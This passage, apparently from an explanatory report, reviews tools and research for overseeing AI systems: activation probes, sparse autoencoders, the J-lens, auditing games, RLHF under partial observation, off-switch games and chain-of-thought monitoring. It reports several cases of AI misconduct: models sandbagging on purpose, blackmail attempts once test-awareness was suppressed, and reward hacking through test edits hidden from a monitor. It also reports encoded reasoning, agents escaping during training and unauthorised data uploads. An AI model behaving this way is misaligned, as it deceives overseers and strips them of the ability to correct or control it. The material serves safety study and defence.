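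Suppose a layer had only two activations, which were (1, 3) and (2, 4) for two honest statements and (3, 1) and (4, 2) for two dishonest ones. Subtracting the second number from the first gives −2 for both honest statements and +2 for both dishonest ones, so the probe can flag anything above zero. Real layers have thousands of activations, but the calculation is the same and takes very little compute.

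A probe gives the overseer a score for one property chosen in advance. Developers measure its recall and false-alarm rate on labelled examples held out from fitting. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* says probes are attractive because activations correspond to the model's own reasoning and the model has difficulty controlling them. It also warns of a substantial risk that probes fail on data unlike the data they were fitted to. Hardly anyone has real examples of a capable agent deceiving its overseers, so developers have to fit the probe to imitations, and good results on more imitations are weak evidence that it would detect real deception.

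A probe may also pick up information that the network encodes but doesn't use, so a high score doesn't prove that the property affected what the model did.

### Sparse features

Sparse autoencoders don't need anyone to name the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands. Training minimises

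‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

where x is the original list of activations, x̂ is the version rebuilt from the features, and fᵢ is how strongly feature i is active. The first term penalises lost information. The second pushes most features to zero, and the number λ sets the balance between the two. Afterwards somebody, usually another AI model, reads the texts that activate each feature most strongly and writes a label for it.

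The overseer gets a list of labelled features. The reconstruction error measures how much the dictionary leaves out, but not whether the labels are right. Researchers can check a label by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new text, but a correct label can still mislead. When Taylor and colleagues examined an ordinary Llama model answering test questions, the most active feature had a label about explaining why the assistant can't fulfil an unethical request, even though the model hadn't explicitly refused anything. An investigator who saw this in a suspect model might well have taken it as evidence of underperformance.

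### Descriptions in ordinary language

People still have to interpret the features that tools such as sparse autoencoders find, as Anthropic notes in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Newer methods produce text instead. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. An engineer could ask such an oracle whether the agent represents a storage volume as live.

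Researchers can't easily tell how good an oracle's answers are. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from that text. If the conversation mentions that the volume holds customer data, a correct answer doesn't show that the oracle has read anything a text monitor would miss. A fair test needs questions whose answers are in the network but not in the text, and researchers need another way to learn those answers.

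*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that needs no known answers during training. It uses two language models. One writes a description of some activations, and the other produces a reconstruction of the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so a description that leaves out a lot should score badly.

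However, the rebuilding error measures the description as a whole. A false sentence about a small part of the activations may hardly change the error, and that sentence might be the one about the live volume.

### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026 Anthropic researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced a cheaper tool that they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The idea is to ask what a set of activations tends to make the model say, now or later. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in the activations would alter the network's final layer, both at that point in the text and at every later point. They average the result over a thousand sample texts, which leaves one grid of numbers, J, per layer. To read a set of activations h, they calculate

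softmax(W · norm(J · h)).

Here norm rescales the numbers, W is the model's own table for converting final-layer activations into word scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The overseer gets a ranked list of single words (strictly, fragments of text).

The researchers tested whether these words affect what the model reports. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and "Soccer" was high on the list just before it answered. When they replaced the "Soccer" pattern in the model's activations with the "Rugby" pattern, the model answered "Rugby". In a larger test, they split the model's representation of each concept into the part the lens can read and the rest. The readable part held only 6 to 7% of the variation, but swapping it put the replacement concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest. An ordinary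 probe can detect information without showing that the model uses it.

The same figures show how much the lens leaves out. A great deal of the model's routine processing never appears in it, and the researchers think well-practised misbehaviour could be equally invisible. A concept with no single-word name may show up in pieces or not at all, and some lists make no sense to anyone. The researchers don't claim that monitoring with the lens would be enough.

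The researchers' most useful result for overseers comes from a scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 reads company emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. As the model read, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. The researchers then removed the patterns for such words and ran the scenario again.

| | Unmodified | "Fake" and similar patterns removed |
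|---|---|---|
| Model stated in its reasoning that this was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

The scenario had only six versions, so 7% is a rough estimate. But a tester who saw only the 180 clean runs would have been too confident. Even with the patterns removed, the model usually refused on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour wasn't only a response to being tested.

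### The model that wanted to please its scorers

Auditing games test whether investigators can use such tools. One group prepares a model with a hidden problem, and another group tries to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a game in 2025 with a model that believed the automated scorers used in its training had biases, such as giving recipes higher scores if they included chocolate. The model tailored its answers to these biases and hid that it was doing so.

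Of the four teams that investigated the model, all three that had its weights and training data discovered the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages through an interface, and it didn't discover the objective.

The game's result is often cited as evidence for interpretability, and some of the winning teams used sparse features. But teams with access got both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from the game which made the difference. The training data included documents describing the scorers' biases, and a team that found one had most of the answer. Only one team lacked access, so a difference in skill or luck could also explain part of the result.

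The J-lens study later examined the same model using only its activations. "Reward" or "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's answers, even when the model was asked what 17 times 23 is. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. The weights therefore contain a trace of the objective that can be read without access to the training data. However, the researchers knew which words to look for. Someone who didn't would have seen them in a list with "ai", "chat" and "assistant", and might have overlooked them.

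### Two underperformers among five

The UK AI Security Institute's game, which Taylor and colleagues describe, also tested for false alarms. One team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless the prompt contained a trigger, Cedar on many tests and Oak on one. The other three were harmless, but the team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion.

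In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try any prompts they liked and examine activations. In the second, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table shows how likely they thought it was that each model was underperforming on purpose.

| Model | Truth | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforms broadly | 25% | 96% |
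| Oak | Underperforms on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

They classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin would get two and a half right on average, but five models are too few to show that they did worse than chance. The rules for winning also encouraged extreme estimates.

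Cedar fooled the investigators because its makers had trained it to copy the outputs of a weaker model, including that model's mistakes. They wrote that Cedar was the only one of the five models that should be released. Yew was that weaker model with extra layers that did nothing. The investigators had a copy without the extra layers and knew it was harmless, but they still found Yew's behaviour suspicious because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better.

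Probes gave a correct warning about Cedar, the most dangerous model. The investigators fitted them to activations recorded while each model played an honest or a dishonest character, and Cedar's deception scores were high across many tests. But the probes also reacted to the double negatives, and the investigators had no good way to correct for that, so they gave the probes little weight. They had access to activations but no reliable estimate of how often such warnings are false.

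Training the models worked better. The investigators repeatedly trained a model on a single correct answer to a test question and checked whether its score on the whole test jumped. Cedar's score did, but Baobab, which had no hidden abilities, also gained 10 percentage points on a science test. The investigators ran out of time to try the method on hacking puzzles, where the researchers later found it would have raised Oak's score by 35 points. With more time and better planning, the investigators would have caught Oak using the access they already had.

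A developer who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to determine whether it was underperforming on purpose. Training on one correct answer restored full performance in both underperformers, but training on other kinds of task didn't improve Oak's performance. The method requires a correct answer to train on, which may not exist for open-ended research tasks. Taylor and colleagues also warn that full performance may be easier to restore in models with an artificial trigger than in models that underperform for their own reasons.

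### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

Games with human teams are expensive, and nobody can repeat them once the answer is out. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the people with an AI investigator, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it 56 models to examine, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers had trained the models not to confess. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one other tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

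| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

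None of the top three methods reads activations. In this experiment, how well the investigator used a tool mattered more than whether it had the tool. The helper model raised the three methods' success rates by about 17 to 23 percentage points without giving the investigator any further access to the model under investigation. The investigator never used raw text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper.

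Tools that read or altered activations raised average success from 40% to 47% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by about 4 points on the models most thoroughly trained against confessing. Models with altered activations sometimes admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. When a model cheated on programming tests by storing the expected answers, sparse features pointed to competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

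In one case, sparse features made a large difference. Without them, the investigator caught a model that was sceptical of AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With features related to AI governance to follow up, it caught the model in 8. But it caught the model in 14 runs with an activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two methods that don't read activations.

Training data seems to matter too. The easiest models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Having them continue raw text worked in 87% of runs, probably because the text they produced resembled those documents. The average success rate was only 22% on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than about 2 points for these models.

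The benchmark favours tools that generate many hypotheses, because the investigator isn't penalised for making nine wrong guesses. There was something to find in all 56 models, so the benchmark can't measure the rate of false alarms, which were the main problem in the UK game. A more capable investigator might also learn more from activations. The highest-scoring methods need control over the raw text a model receives, which companies that rent a model often don't have.

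### Confidence, reliability and good tests

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for examining models' internals in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He called it unacceptable to know so little about how such powerful systems work, and set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

The experiments support his view that the tools are needed more than they support his hopes for them. Cedar's outputs gave the investigators no reason to suspect it, and the blackmail scenario showed a risk that clean behaviour had hidden. But the investigators in the UK game didn't trust the probe that was right about Cedar, and the activation tools in *AuditBench* failed on the hardest models. The J-lens is newer than either comparison and may do better, but most of the evidence for it comes from cases where its developers already knew what was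 wrong.

Neel Nanda, who led an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was more sceptical in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, published the same year. He didn't think interpretability was on course to give high confidence that a model isn't deceptive, because its tools make errors and can't show that they have found everything. He also doubted behavioural methods would provide that confidence, and recommended using interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

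Combining several kinds of evidence fits the results best so far, because each kind revealed something that another missed and none was reliable by itself. But extra layers add less protection if they fail on the same models, as nearly all the tools did on the most thoroughly trained models in *AuditBench*.

Other researchers put most of their effort into better behavioural tests. Two results support this approach. Well-designed prompts beat every activation tool that Sheshadri and colleagues tried, and the most effective method in the UK game was to train a model and watch its scores. That second method needs access to the weights, or at least a way to train the model, so it is not the same as testing from outside. Behavioural evidence still has the weakness that agents A and B illustrate.

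How much overseers need to see inside the network depends on the decision they face. An overseer who has to block a deletion doesn't need to read the model's activations. The case for reading them is much stronger when a developer is deciding whether to give a system powers it has never had, because the developer must predict behaviour that no safe test can show. Even then, a list of suggestive words is weak evidence until someone checks it against what the model does. Researchers did this well in the blackmail experiment. They used the lens to find out what the model seemed to believe about its situation, changed that apparent belief, and got behaviour that anyone could read in the transcript.

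## What happens to the information when a system is rewarded for how it looks?

Actions, written reasoning and activations can all become worse evidence once developers use them to score a system during training. This problem differs from a faulty instrument, such as the valve light at Three Mile Island, which misled operators but would have been just as wrong if nobody had relied on it. An independent sensor on the valve would have exposed the error.

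*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the other problem. In 1902 the government of Hanoi paid citizens for every rat tail they handed in. People began farming rats, and the city ended up with more of them. The count of tails was accurate, but it stopped being a guide to the number of rats because the government was paying for tails.

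Reinforcement learning can have this effect on an AI system even if the system doesn't intend it. The factory workers who hid their shortcuts from managers had to think of doing so, whereas training strengthens whatever behaviour scored highly. If the scorer can't distinguish good work from work that only looks good, training strengthens both, and the system tends to end up producing whichever is easier. An independent check still helps, but it is much safer to rely on while its results aren't used in the score.

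### Ratings from someone who sees only the log

Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare pairs of answers or sessions and pick the better one. An algorithm infers what the raters value from their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the system to produce more of it. Earlier mathematical analyses assumed that raters saw everything that happened in a session. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and studies raters who see only part of a session, such as its log.

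Let G be what a session was really worth to the rater. The rater can't see G, so they consider everything that might have produced this log and take the average value of those possibilities, weighted by how likely each one seems. Lang and colleagues call this estimate G_obs. With enough comparisons, training favours the behaviour with the highest average G_obs, although the rater wants the highest average G. The rater can make two kinds of error:

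overestimation: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

The definitions of the two failures compare the trained behaviour with the behaviour that would really have been best:

- Deceptive inflation means that the rater overestimates the trained behaviour by more, on average, and that it also looks better to them.
- Overjustification means that the rater underestimates the trained behaviour by less, on average, but that it is really worth less.

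Scott Emmons, who worked on the paper, illustrated both with childhood memories in an interview with Daniel Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024). A child who has to clean the house but wants to play can sweep the dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. Or he can keep carrying the broom through the living room so that his parents see him working. This is overjustification, because it takes longer and blocks their view of the television.

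In the paper's main example, an agent installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point. It can then stop or try to install a second package. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also run the installation with error messages switched off, which conceals a failure. The rater dislikes concealed failures, so in the version below they subtract 6. A concealed failure leaves the same log as stopping after the driver, so a rater who sees that log has to guess which happened.

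In case 1, the installation works half the time, and a rater who sees the ambiguous log thinks there is a 50% chance that it hides a failure. In case 2, the installation works only 10% of the time, and the rater puts that chance at 90%.

| After installing the driver, the agent | Case 1: real value | Case 1: rater's estimate | Case 2: real value | Case 2: rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
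| Tries the package, errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries the package, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In case 1 the agent should try the package with errors shown, but training favours hiding them, because a rater who sees no error allows for the chance that the attempt worked. The rater overestimates the value of hiding errors by 1.5 points on average. Training would favour showing errors only if the rater put the chance of a concealed failure above 83%.

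Case 2 shows that more suspicion doesn't solve the problem. The agent should stop, but stopping looks so much like a cover-up that training rewards a visible attempt that will probably fail. The rater's average underestimate falls from 5.4 points to zero, but the session loses 3.5 points of real value. No level of suspicion would make training reward stopping the most, because a hidden attempt looks the same to the rater as stopping if it fails and much better if it succeeds.

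Lang and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Suppose training settles on a behaviour that looks best but isn't, and the behaviour that is best doesn't look best. The trained behaviour then looks better than the best one but is worth less, so the gap between its appearance and reality, G_obs − G, must be larger on average. That gap equals the overestimate, E⁺, minus the underestimate, E⁻. Compared with the best behaviour, the trained one must therefore have a higher average overestimate, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower average underestimate, which is overjustification, or both.

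The proof assumes that what happened in the session fully determines the log, but not that the agent has any idea what the rater believes. Emmons told Filan that the definition of deception deliberately leaves out the agent's mental processes and covers behaviour that a system learns by trial and error. This makes the definition easier to apply than most others, but people may reasonably hesitate to call some of the cases it covers deceptive.

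Filan also suggested that overjustification appeals to anyone worried about AI systems going wrong, because the agent spends effort on keeping people informed. In an early deployment, an overseer might gladly accept that use of effort. In case 2, however, it involves attempting something the agent should have left alone. A coding agent, for example, could run a risky command to prove that it had not already run it in secret.

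### Correcting for what the rater cannot see

If a developer knew exactly what a rater could see and what the rater would infer from it, the learning algorithm could account for both. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated raters on four cases, including the two above. Ordinary training produced the wrong behaviour in all four, and the corrected version produced the right one in three.

It failed in case 1 for a reason that more ratings could not fix. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the error messages were turned off, so the rater's choices reveal only the average value of these two outcomes, not the value of each. An algorithm could assign an enormous value to succeeding with errors hidden and still be consistent with the ratings. Case 2 has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the correct result there to luck.

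When no such ambiguity exists, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes about what the rater values. But somebody still has to describe those beliefs, which vary between people, and nobody forms a belief about the complete state of a complicated computer system. A more practical option is to pay for full inspections of some sessions and combine those ratings with cheaper ones. Raters could also ask the system what happened, but getting truthful answers is the unsolved problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

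### Why a helpful system might not ask

In the cases so far, training has pushed the system away from what people want. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) finds that missing information can give a system a reason to avoid human control even when it wants exactly what its user wants.

Their work extends a game that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. An AI assistant can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait for a person to allow the action or switch it off. Both players receive the same payoff. In the original game, the person knows everything the assistant knows, and an assistant with a rational user never has a reason to avoid the off switch.

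In the new version, each player may know something the other doesn't. Suppose a user wants to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that is equally likely to suit 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. If nobody runs the code, the payoff is zero. Otherwise, the payoff is as follows.

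| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because the average payoff from agreeing is −1. A user with version 2.0 should agree, because her average payoff is +2. The average payoff over all four combinations is 1.

They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The user can then infer from any question that the code is new, which she couldn't do if the assistant always asked. She therefore refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, which raises the average payoff to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

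Garber and colleagues prove that always asking does not lower the average payoff if the assistant has no relevant information that the person lacks, or if it can pass on everything it has observed. In the file example, an assistant that could tell the user which code it had written could leave every decision to her, and the average payoff would be 2. This gives the three engineers a good reason to insist that their agent's requests for permission include what it has found out about the target of a command. If the agent only asks "may I proceed?", they have to decide with less information than it has.

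Between these extremes, giving the user more information can make the assistant ask less. In a variant of the game, the computer may run version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. Under the best plan, the assistant always asks if the user can see only the first digit, but runs one of the two kinds of code without asking if she can see the full number. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but she loses the chance to veto half of the actions. The assistant can also ask less often when it has less information or can send a few more messages.

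More information never lowers the payoff when both players follow the best joint plan. It can lower the payoff if the user decides as if the assistant had asked its question at random. The assistant could then have a reason to prefer a less informed user, even though it shares her goals.

Acting without permission is still not a fault within the game, since by assumption it serves the user. But if the payoff leaves out something she cares about, an assistant that acts without asking also removes her chance to notice. A payoff learned from raters who saw only a log might well leave something out. The game is also limited to one round and assumes that asking carries no penalty. Garber and colleagues don't know how often cases like their examples arise in practice.

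### When the monitor helps to set the score

A developer whose monitor can recognise cheating in a model's written reasoning will be tempted to use that monitor in training, by penalising the model for whatever it flags.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used such a monitor. While the company was training what was then its most capable model, two ways of cheating on programming tests spread to nearly every training task. The monitor, an older model called GPT-4o, caught 95% of these cases when it read both the reasoning and the actions, and 60% when it read only the actions. The researchers used the flagged cases to find and fix faults in the training tasks.

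They then tested what happens when the monitor's verdict becomes part of the reward. They gave a less advanced model programming tasks in which it could edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this. They could detect cheating independently of the monitor by restoring the original tests and running them again. The monitor read only the chain of thought.

When the reward depended on the tests alone, the model cheated more and more but wrote openly about it, and the monitor's recall approached 100%. A second model earned its reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor raised no alarm. It produced more genuine solutions and cheated less than the first model, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero. Baker and colleagues say they were the first to show this effect experimentally.

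A developer without the independent check would have seen the alarms stop and the test results improve. Early in training, the improvement was real, because the model trained with the monitor solved more tasks honestly than the model trained without it and cheated no more. The problem appeared later, and the monitor did not detect it.

The researchers also tried using the monitor as a filter. They let each model make up to 32 attempts at a task and accepted the first one that the monitor passed. Halfway through training, the monitor often rejected all 32 attempts by the model that had never trained against it. This is inconvenient, but it lets the developer see that something is wrong. The filter added almost nothing for the model that had trained against the monitor, because that model had already learned to pass.

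This experiment made concealment unusually easy. A monitor that could also see the edits to the tests would have had direct evidence of the cheating. Baker and colleagues expect complicated misbehaviour to be harder to carry out without revealing it in the reasoning, but they expect this difficulty to lessen as models become able to do more without writing anything down. GPT-6 Astra has since become able to do more this way.

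### Monitors can fail without being in the score

Anwar and colleagues ran similar experiments with small open models on three kinds of task, each with a flaw that made cheating possible. In the coding tasks, the model could see both of the tests that determined its reward, while a third, hidden test checked whether its program worked in general. In the mathematics tasks, the scorer accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. In the third kind of task, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a formal language, and the scorer checked only the translation's grammar, so a meaningless statement could pass.

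The monitor received the request and the chain of thought. The table shows how often its verdict was right at the end of training and, in brackets, the share of answers that involved cheating.

| What training rewarded | Coding | Mathematics | Translation into Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score only | 92% (96%) | 32% (99%) | 16% (85%) |
| Task score and passing the monitor | 28% (72%) | 6% (97%) | 1% (98%) |
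| Both, plus a mutual-information reward | 89% (12%) | 94% (1%) | 51% (26%) |

The second row agrees with OpenAI's result. In the coding tasks, 72% of answers involved cheating, and the monitor was right 28% of the time, as it would have been if it had never raised an alarm.

The first row is more surprising because the monitor caught only about a third of the cheating in mathematics, even though nobody had rewarded these models for passing a monitor. On the Lean tasks, it did about as well as no monitor. A larger model from another family, Gemma-4-12B, produced a similar result on those tasks. One likely reason is that these shortcuts require no working out, so the models don't need to write them down. Developers can't assume that reasoning will stay informative just because they haven't rewarded models for passing a monitor.

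Legibility scores did not reveal the problem either. On a scale from 0 to 4, the Lean model trained to pass the monitor scored 4.0 for legibility, although the monitor was right about it less than 1% of the time. Its coverage score was only about 1.

### Keeping the chain of thought out of the reward

Baker and colleagues conclude that it may be safer to leave the chain of thought unrestricted and use it only for monitoring. Developers would score what a model does but not how it reasons. OpenAI believes it largely kept to this policy with GPT-6 Astra.

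This policy has two drawbacks. Unrestricted reasoning may contain material that a developer doesn't want to show customers, such as details of a dangerous chemical that the model considers before refusing a request. The developer can instead show them a summary written by a separate model. Grading the reasoning might also have improved the model's ability and behaviour, and those improvements are harder to replace, so the developer may have to release a somewhat weaker or more expensive model.

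The rule is also easy to break by accident. A scoring program that receives a whole transcript will read the reasoning along with the answer unless someone removes the reasoning first. Customers can't check for this, so they depend on the developer to look for such mistakes and report them.

Even a developer who follows the rule perfectly may put pressure on the reasoning indirectly. Baker and colleagues list several ways this could happen:

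- The same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to sound harmless may change the reasoning too.
- Users may see summaries of the reasoning when they choose between two answers, and their choices then feed into training.
- A penalty for long reasoning may lead a model to do more of its work without writing it down.
- Before reinforcement learning begins, developers may train a model on written examples whose reasoning is already uninformative.

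Repairing faults in training tasks can have the same effect. Suppose a model can exploit 100 faults, and its reasoning reveals 95 of them to the monitor. If the developer repairs those 95, the only cheating that can still be rewarded is exploiting the five faults that the monitor can't detect, even though nobody graded the model's reasoning. OpenAI repaired its own training tasks this way. Baker and colleagues found no evidence that this caused harm, and they expect indirect pressures to matter less than training against a monitor. Using the monitor's alarms to make repairs still makes sense, since leaving known faults in place would reward cheating directly.

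### Training for reasoning that reveals more

If reasoning can become uninformative without anyone grading it, a developer might do better to train for informative reasoning from the start, as Anwar and colleagues argue. The most direct method, rewarding a model whenever a monitor reaches the correct verdict about it, worked well on all three kinds of task. But this method requires knowing the correct verdict for every training example, and a developer who knew that could punish the cheating directly.

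Their main proposal needs no such labels. It rewards the model when its answer depends on its own reasoning. The model attempts each task 16 times, and for each attempt the developer calculates

log π(o | z, x) − log [average of π(o | zₖ, x) over the 16 attempts].

Here x is the task, o is the answer, z is the reasoning before it, zₖ is the reasoning from the kth of 16 attempts, and π is the probability the model gives the answer. If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and an average of 0.2 across the reasoning from all 16 attempts, the result is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. If the reasoning makes no difference, the result is zero. The developer divides the result by the length of the answer, scales it, caps it and adds it to the reward. Averaged over many tasks, the log ratio estimates the mutual information between reasoning and answer, which is related to the quantity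 in the bound on monitors discussed earlier.

Adding this reward greatly reduced cheating on all three kinds of task, even though the model still earned points for passing the monitor. The share of genuinely correct answers rose from 25% to 71% in coding and from 1% to 19% in mathematics. Coverage scores also improved.

Monitor accuracy also rose, but that is weaker evidence than it seems. When only 1% of answers involve cheating, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time, and the real monitor was right 94% of the time. On the Lean tasks, one that never raised an alarm would have been right about 74% of the time, while the real monitor was right 51% of the time. These figures show that cheating became rarer, but not that the monitor would catch the cheating that remained.

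Reasoning that reveals the answer may not reveal the property an overseer cares about. A model could also earn part of the reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. On the Lean tasks, 53% of the reasoning texts contained the complete answer, while none of those from a model that researchers had rewarded for correct translations did. Removing the copied passages hardly changed the monitor's accuracy, so copying doesn't explain the gains. When Anwar and colleagues told a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, how the reward worked and how to exploit it, a grader found deliberate attempts to do so in only about 1% of its answers.

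A more serious risk is that the model will reason in a private code, which earns as much as plain English because the calculation uses the model's own probabilities. Researchers tested this by giving a small model arithmetic problems and rewarding it for reaching the right answer while making the monitor expect a wrong one. One of five runs with the mutual-information reward ended in heavily encoded reasoning. That run had by far the highest mutual information of any, and the monitor rejected nearly all of its reasoning. The model also became very bad at arithmetic, which suggests that small models can't yet reason well in code, but a more capable model might.

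Anwar and colleagues suggest that developers could calculate the reward from the monitor's probabilities instead, so that a code the monitor couldn't read would earn no reward. They haven't tried this, and they expect the reward to be harder to estimate and to train with. It would also make the reward depend on a monitor again, so the developer would need a different monitor, kept out of training, to check whether the reasoning had really become more informative.

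## How can one decide whether overseers see enough of a given AI system?

Overseers see enough of a system if they can tell when to step in to prevent each harm that matters, and still have time to do it. Nobody can check this for AI systems in general, but a team can check it for one system with a known set of permissions. The check takes six steps, which borrow from control theory and from the way reactor engineers choose their instruments:

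1. List the harms and, for each one, an intervention that would prevent it.
2. Find pairs of situations that need different interventions but look the same to the overseer.
3. For each pair, add an observation that separates the two situations, or remove the permission that makes the difference matter.
4. Check that noticing, deciding and acting together take less time than the harm does.
5. Plant failures and count how many the overseer catches.
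6. Start again whenever the model, its tools or its monitors change.

### Situations that look alike

The three engineers might begin with the obvious harms. Their coding agent could delete live data, send customer records outside the company, hand in faulty work that looks finished, or follow instructions that somebody planted in a web page. Incident reports can add harms that few people would think to list. *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, in Hürriyet Daily News, summarises six reports that OpenAI published in September 2026 about misbehaviour during training or testing. One model wanted a source to cite in its answer, so it put a file of research data online, which nobody had allowed it to do. Another left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user.

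For each harm, the engineers then look for a harmless session that would have left the same log, since a supervisor can't treat two sessions differently if their logs are the same.

| What the log shows | Harmless case | Harmful case | Observation that separates them | Permission to remove instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A volume deletion | Test volume | Live volume | The hosting provider's record of which volume is live | Credential for the live volume |
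| A file upload | Test results | Customer records | A scan of the file before it leaves | Uploads to outside addresses |
| All tests passed | Bug fixed | Expected answers stored in the code | Extra tests that the agent can't see | Releasing code without review |
| A search for a login key | The user's task needs it | A web page asked for it | A record of where the instruction came from | Web access while the agent holds keys |
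| No bug found | Bug too hard for the agent | Agent held back | None that works reliably | Relying on this answer |

The volume deletion is the easiest to fix. The hosting provider already records which volume is live, so a program can check this before each deletion without relying on anything the agent wrote. The login key is harder, because a language model processes the user's request and the web page as one text, and the log doesn't show which of them led to a command. The engineers would probably do better to keep agents that hold keys away from outside pages.

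Removing a permission also makes the remaining alarms easier to interpret. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should train its most advanced models without live internet access. Because no internet connection is legitimate in such a training run, a monitor doesn't have to judge each one.

When the engineers have no way to tell the two cases apart, as with the bug that the agent didn't find, they can avoid decisions that depend on the difference. For instance, they shouldn't treat the agent's failure to find a security flaw as evidence that there isn't one.

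Any such list will have gaps. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) raises this worry in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* about OpenAI's safety plans, which also list risks. The engineers can reduce the danger by making the agent ask before taking any kind of action they haven't considered. If that produces more requests than three people can read carefully, the engineers will have to extend the list or remove more permissions. A separate backup makes detecting deletions less important, because a deletion that anyone can undo in ten minutes isn't worth much effort to detect.

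### Is there time to act?

The time available to an overseer runs from the first sign they could notice to when the damage is done. It has to cover the wait until the next monitoring check, the time to raise an alarm, the time people take to decide, and the time the intervention takes to work.

OpenAI has published enough figures for readers to do most of this calculation for its own work. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart for its most advanced training runs and its employees' coding agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives its targets for alerts and for the decision to pause after the most serious alarms. The engineers' figures in the table are invented.

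| Delay | OpenAI's targets | Three engineers, on a working day |
|---|---|---|
| Until the next check | Up to 30 minutes | 2 seconds |
| Until the alert | Up to 30 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Until the decision | Up to 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Until the pause takes effect | Not published | 1 minute |
| Total | About 90 minutes, plus the pause | About 16 minutes |

OpenAI has been faster than this in practice. When the company replayed the July break-in, its new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In September a model in training reached the live internet through a network misconfiguration. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

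A human who responds within ninety minutes has ample time when the harm is 30 hours away. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so a program has to decide whether to block an action like that.

If a guard delays such deletions by 24 hours, the engineers have enough time on a working day, when they need 16 minutes. But an alert that arrives at 6 p.m. on Friday may go unread until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. The delay therefore has to be three days unless somebody is on call at weekends.

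Slow responses reduce the value of a good monitor. If a monitor catches 99% of harmful actions and people respond in time to 90% of its alarms, they prevent about 89% of those actions.

### Three hundred planted failures

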